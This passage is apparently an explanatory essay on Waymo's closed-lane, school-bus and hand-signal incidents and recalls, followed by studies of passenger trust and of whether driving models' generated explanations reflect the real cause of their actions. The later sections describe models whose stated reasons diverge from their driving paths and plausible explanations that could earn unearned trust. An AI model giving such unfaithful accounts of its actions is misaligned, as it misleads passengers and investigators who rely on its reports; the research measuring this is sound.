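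The new software addressed both faults. It recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more when a car entered one. It began sending out the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

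Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo listed eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November in the recall documents, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

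California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars still drive on surface streets, and it continues to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

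On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, numbered 26E086. It covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth-generation cars recalled in June. Waymo attributes the problem to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This doesn't explain why the cars do so. Waymo is still working on a final fix and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

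Something similar happened when developers trained Go programs on one kind of ring and the programs then lost to a slightly different one. The comparison is loose, since nobody was searching for weaknesses in Waymo's cars. It is also unclear whether the autumn entries came from new kinds of closure or from faults that the June update had failed to remove. Waymo can also keep its cars away from such situations while it works on the problem, which a Go program cannot do.

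### Stopped school buses

Throughout the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights while children get on or off. Most buses also extend a stop sign on an arm from the driver's side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm. NHTSA describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the record of an investigation it opened that October.

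Waymo explained its school-bus incidents in a recall of 3,067 cars, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

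The feature existed before August without causing this behaviour, so a change elsewhere in the software exposed the problem. Driving on is sensible when a car really is in a bus's way, but the feature should not have overridden the duty to wait for a school bus with its lights flashing.

Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

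In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car facing a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

Five human-driven vehicles also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The August change does not explain this incident, because the car had stopped properly and moved off only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The case also shows that people often break this rule.

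On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the 2025 fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

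Most incidents came after the fix, but this could have happened even if the cars did not get worse, because the August software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete and the period since then is much longer. The fix may have reduced the rate of violations, but it did not end them, and the NHTSA query is meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

### A police officer's signal

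Waymo's other recall of 19 November, numbered 26E087, also covers 4,488 cars and concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, describes the crash behind it, which happened on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

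The article suggests that the car did not retain the order once the officer was out of sight. That is possible, and it would resemble the racing agent that could not overtake without a memory of cars it no longer saw. It is also possible that the software stored the signal but treated it as over when the officer disappeared. The repair would then have to change when an instruction lapses rather than what the software stores. Waymo finished sending out an update for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

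### Better on average, worse in some scenes

These incidents are consistent with the 82%, because an average over all miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. A rare scene barely affects it, even when the cars handle that scene badly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 10,000 of them past closed lanes. On ordinary roads, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.7. Near closed lanes, human drivers have 20 per million miles and the fleet has 200.

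| | Miles | Injury crashes, people | Injury crashes, fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99,990,000 | 400.0 | 70.0 |
| Near closed lanes | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 400.2 | 72.0 |

The fleet has 82.5% fewer crashes than human drivers on ordinary roads and 82.0% fewer overall. Someone who reads only the overall figure would miss the problem at closed lanes, where a road worker would face ten times the usual danger.

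The real incidents affect Waymo's figure even less. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in its eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn. This is only mildly reassuring, because eleven incidents are too few to reveal a moderate risk. If each had a 10% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of no collisions at all.

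Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars handle closed lanes worse than people do. A fair comparison would need the number of closures that the cars and human drivers each met, and the number they each entered. Eleven entries would be a poor record over a few hundred closures but might be a good one over a hundred thousand. The same information is missing for school buses, and people evidently pass stopped buses too. However, these failures have recurred after updates meant to prevent them.

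Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars tend to make mistakes together. They run largely the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. Seven cars entered the Bay Area lanes on the same day, and three entered the closure near Burlingame. Shared software also let Waymo update its whole driverless fleet in about two weeks in June, but a faulty update spreads just as easily, as the August 2025 change showed.

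Waymo's cars have had trouble in other situations too. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. It also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles after some drove into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In San Francisco, its cars shut down during a power outage and disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks. Each situation is rare, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will meet many like them every year, and engineers can't list them all in advance.

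### Tracing a failure to its cause

Waymo has made only part of its design public, so outsiders can't tell from these incidents which component failed. When a car enters a closed lane, its sensors may have missed the cones, or its software may have misjudged what they meant, predicted another vehicle's movement wrongly, lacked information about a planned closure, or given the closure too little weight. These failures would look much the same from the roadside. The school-bus filing narrows the cause to a prediction change and a rule about blocking other vehicles, but that is Waymo's own account, and the January case had a different immediate cause.

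Researchers can run controlled tests on their own models. The simulated driver TerraZero scored lower in scenes such as roadworks and accident sites than in ordinary traffic, but the two scores come from different sets of scenes, so the hazards may not explain the whole gap. Fail2Drive, a benchmark for driving models, allows a cleaner comparison because it pairs each of 100 ordinary routes with a matching one that has an unfamiliar change, much as HackAtari pairs a game with an altered version.

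None of these models is Waymo's system, and their scores can't show why its cars drove between the cones. But the same kind of test would suit a regulator deciding whether to let the cars back onto freeways. Waymo could drive them, with a specialist behind the wheel, past the same stretch of road with and without a closure. It could then vary the cones, signs, lighting and traffic, because a car that handles the closure near Burlingame correctly may still fail at one with a different layout.

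## Explaining a driving system's actions to its passengers

A passenger sees a manoeuvre once and gets at most a short message about it, whereas a regulator can have a car driven past the same road closure several times and compare the results. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) asked drivers to imagine a scene where such a message would matter. A self-driving car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street with no obstacle in sight, and then a school comes into view from behind some trees.

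### Comfort, prediction and cause

A car's screen might display "Slowing for a school" as the car brakes. This message can be meant to make passengers comfortable, help them predict the car's behaviour, or report what caused the braking. It is a faithful explanation only if it gives the actual cause.

Now suppose the software had mistaken a tree's shadow for an obstacle, and a separate program picked the most likely reason from a map. The passenger relaxes just as much, because they can see the school. They will expect the car to slow at every school, but it may not slow at one without trees. The message also hides a fault that could make the car brake for a shadow on a fast road. An engineer could find the fault by replaying the scene in simulation without the school. If the car still brakes, the school was not the cause.

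A passenger can sometimes predict a car's actions well without knowing their true cause. If the car had slowed because its map gives a limit of 20 km/h for that street, a message saying it slowed for a school would be slightly wrong but still useful, since low limits are common near schools.

### What people say about trust

*What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 people who had ridden in self-driving cars or read a lot about them. Twenty-one felt uneasy when they could not understand the car's behaviour, particularly when it was unexpected, and 27 expected to trust the car more if it explained its actions. These answers are good evidence of what people want, but the respondents were only predicting how explanations would affect them.

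The team then built a system that combines a bird's-eye view of the traffic, a map, text and a voice. It stays silent while nothing changes, announces turns, and adds a reason only for sudden events such as a pedestrian in the road. Volunteers rode in a simulator without the system and, at least a day later, with it. The share who rated their trust at 3 or less out of 5 fell from 47% to 14%.

This result is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues report 19 valid participants, but the percentages for the second ride are consistent with only 14. If the other five had all remained distrustful, the share expressing trust would have been 7 of 19, or 37%. Everyone also had the system on the second ride, so familiarity with the simulator could explain part of the change.

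Ratings of trust also depend on people's existing attitudes. Tanevska and colleagues showed 206 drivers two imagined scenes, the school street and a highway where another car cuts in. Drivers with more negative attitudes towards self-driving cars trusted the car less (correlation −0.58), and those who trusted it in one scene tended to trust it in the other (0.58).

### What people ask and what they learn

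Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, let people ask their own questions. Seventeen participants watched 30-second driving videos, some with crashes or near-crashes, and typed questions to what they believed was the car. A researcher typed the replies. The participants asked more than 300 questions:

| Purpose of the question | Share | Example |
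|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenging a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| Learning about the surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

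In a second experiment, 83 people watched videos of crashes and near-crashes, then took a quiz on what had happened. Some saw only the videos. Others also got a written explanation, a chatbot that answered questions, or both. The median score was 57 with the videos alone, 58 with the chatbot, and 65 with the written explanation, with or without the chatbot. The chatbot correctly answered about 95% of questions about the scene. People who had the chatbot without the written explanation asked mostly about other things, so passengers may not know what they need to ask.

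Unlike the trust ratings, the quiz measured understanding, but only of the scene. The written explanation had already supplied most of the facts it covered, and it did not test whether people could predict the car's next move. The explanations also could not show why any software acted, because people had driven the cars in the videos. In one exchange, the chatbot attributed a near-collision to its attention being on communication, presumably because the human driver's had been.

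### Wrong explanations and a racing coach

Kaufman's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), tested the effect of wrong explanations when the car drives correctly. In an online experiment, 232 people each watched nine simulated scenes in three versions with identical driving. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the explanation was correct in one version, gave a cyclist as the reason in another, and in the third stated that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The table gives average ratings out of 10 and the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control.

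| Explanation | Comfort | Satisfaction with explanation | Confidence in the car's driving | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, right reason | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 37% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 24% |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 16% |

People lost confidence in the driving although it had not changed. Losing confidence is less sensible if a separate program writes the explanations than if they come from the same software that detects pedestrians, since a car that takes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make worse mistakes. The differences may also be larger than on a real ride, because each person could compare all three versions.

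Reliance is justified when people rely on a car that drives well and stop relying on one that drives badly. The cars in this experiment always drove properly, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people spot bad driving. It also had no condition without an explanation, so it does not show that a correct explanation increases trust.

Another of Kaufman's experiments measured how well people drove after an explanation. In a motion simulator, 41 people new to racing drove a track before and after watching an AI coach drive it. One group watched without instruction. The others heard where to drive, heard where to drive and why, or saw the ideal line on the track and heard why it was best. Compared with the uninstructed group, people who only heard where to drive and people who saw the line ended up about 0.3 metres closer to the ideal line. Those who heard both where to drive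 and why showed no significant gain, and in interviews they complained of too much spoken information.

Trust in self-driving cars rose in the experiment as a whole, with no significant difference between the groups. Watching the car drive well may therefore have mattered more than the explanations, although groups of 10 or 11 people are too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations. Kaufman based the coach's advice on what human instructors tell their pupils, not on the program that drove the car, which had learned by reinforcement learning. The advice could therefore teach people where to steer without accurately explaining why the program steered there.

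### Driving models that produce sentences

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 first generates one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A second component then generates the path.

The sentence comes before the path but may not be the reason for it. The component that generates the path also has information from the images and can ignore the sentence, so the sentence and the path may both follow from the same images.

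To test whether the text matters, *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the driving of a model called SimLingo with and without generated text on 220 simulated routes. Generating text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. The model completed about 67% of routes successfully when it generated text at nearly every moment and 70% when it generated none.

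BLUE adds a small network that controls whether the system generates text at each moment. The system generated text about a fifth of the time, and its success rate rose to 76%. This is a good result for driving, but a passenger would get no text for the other four fifths of the ride. The experiment also doesn't show whether the content of the text matters, or whether it is true.

### Changing the words

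Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the content directly. They kept the images the same, replaced the model's own text with an edited version, and measured the average distance between the new path and the original one. Any edit can disturb a network, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted it:

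effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. The table gives the average effects in metres, and the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes than the others.

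| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when the text was removed than when the decision in it was changed. For ORION, an opposite instruction had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1 with added reinforcement learning, did respond to the meaning of the text, but its path hardly changed when the text was removed, presumably because the images already contain the information.

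Comparing the effect of the text with the effect of blanking the cameras is a demanding test, since no sentence should affect the driving as much as sight does. A strong response to the text is also not always desirable, because a car that follows a false sentence against the evidence of its cameras is more dangerous than one that ignores it.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases (93%) on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 (89%) on another. The figures were 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5, no better than chance. The check may understate how well the Alpamayo models' text matches their paths, because a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right can still end to the right of the starting direction.

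AutoVLA's text is therefore the better guide to which way the car will go, even though changing its content has less effect on the path. It could be useful to a passenger who only wants to predict the car's movements, but an investigator could not rely on it to find out why the car turned.

In a third test, the researchers erased from the images an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The models' new explanations consistently left out that object, so the models do base their reasons on what is in view. The path did not always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from a nudge right to a nudge left but drove almost the same path. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

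In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on causal questions and on the accuracy of their paths. A typical question might be whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The correlation between right answers and path error was −0.1, but with 13 models a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5 would fit that result. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path stayed the same. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues shows that this last result does not hold in general.

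### Rewarding consistent explanations

Developers usually reward a driving model for accurate paths, which does little to make its explanations true. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

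One remedy is a second model, Pinocchio, which checks each response for consistency. The driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then produces a path. Pinocchio checks that the description fits the images, that each later step fits the one before it, and that the path fits the justification. Training with its scores as a reward raised measured faithfulness by 18% compared with training on path error alone, and by 4% compared with an existing method that rewards agreement between words and actions. The driving model also responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to artificially created rare scenes.

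Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation consistent with the car's path is not guaranteed to be faithful. A model could learn to produce a coherent explanation that matches its path while choosing the path in some other way. Consistent text should help passengers predict what the car will do, but only experiments that change the text or the scene can show what caused an action.

### Whether fluent explanations make people safer

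The case for explanations rests partly on a simulator study by Koo and colleagues, which Kaufman describes. Drivers were safest when told both what the car was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only why. Unlike these drivers, who can act on what they learn, a robotaxi passenger can do little more than ask for help or end the ride. Foutter and colleagues make a different argument, that a model whose reasoning really determines its actions should cope better with rare situations.

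Conversely, a fluent message may earn trust whether or not it is true. Kaufman cites work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system anyway. Kaufman's participants did react to errors, but they could see that the explanation had called a pedestrian a cyclist. The two findings are compatible if people react to mistakes they can see and accept those they can't.

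Explanations may be riskiest where passengers want them most. People feel uneasy when a car brakes for no visible reason, and they can't check the reason it gives. A plausible explanation could falsely reassure them, as importance maps of Atari agents did researchers. Nobody in these studies rode with a model that drove badly but gave good explanations, so the danger of unearned trust is only a reasonable inference. Developers could reduce it by having the car announce its next manoeuvre, which passengers can check within seconds, and give a reason only when tests like those of Manalu and colleagues support it. Such tests should use new scenes, just as researchers scored chess explanations on new positions.

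### What a robotaxi passenger sees

Kaufman names Waymo and Tesla as companies whose commercial cars already offer passengers some explanation. Waymo's passenger screen shows a simplified live picture of the road, with the vehicles and people the car has detected and the path it intends to take. This helps a passenger predict the next few seconds. A passenger can also use it to answer a question such as "Did you see the other car try to merge?", which Molaei and colleagues class as a question about the surroundings, the smallest of their five groups. The screen does not show which of the detected objects made the car slow down.

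None of the experiments described here tested Waymo's screen. On the May ride into a closed freeway lane, a faithful message would have told the passenger that the car had missed the closure or given it too little weight, and the passenger would have been rightly alarmed.
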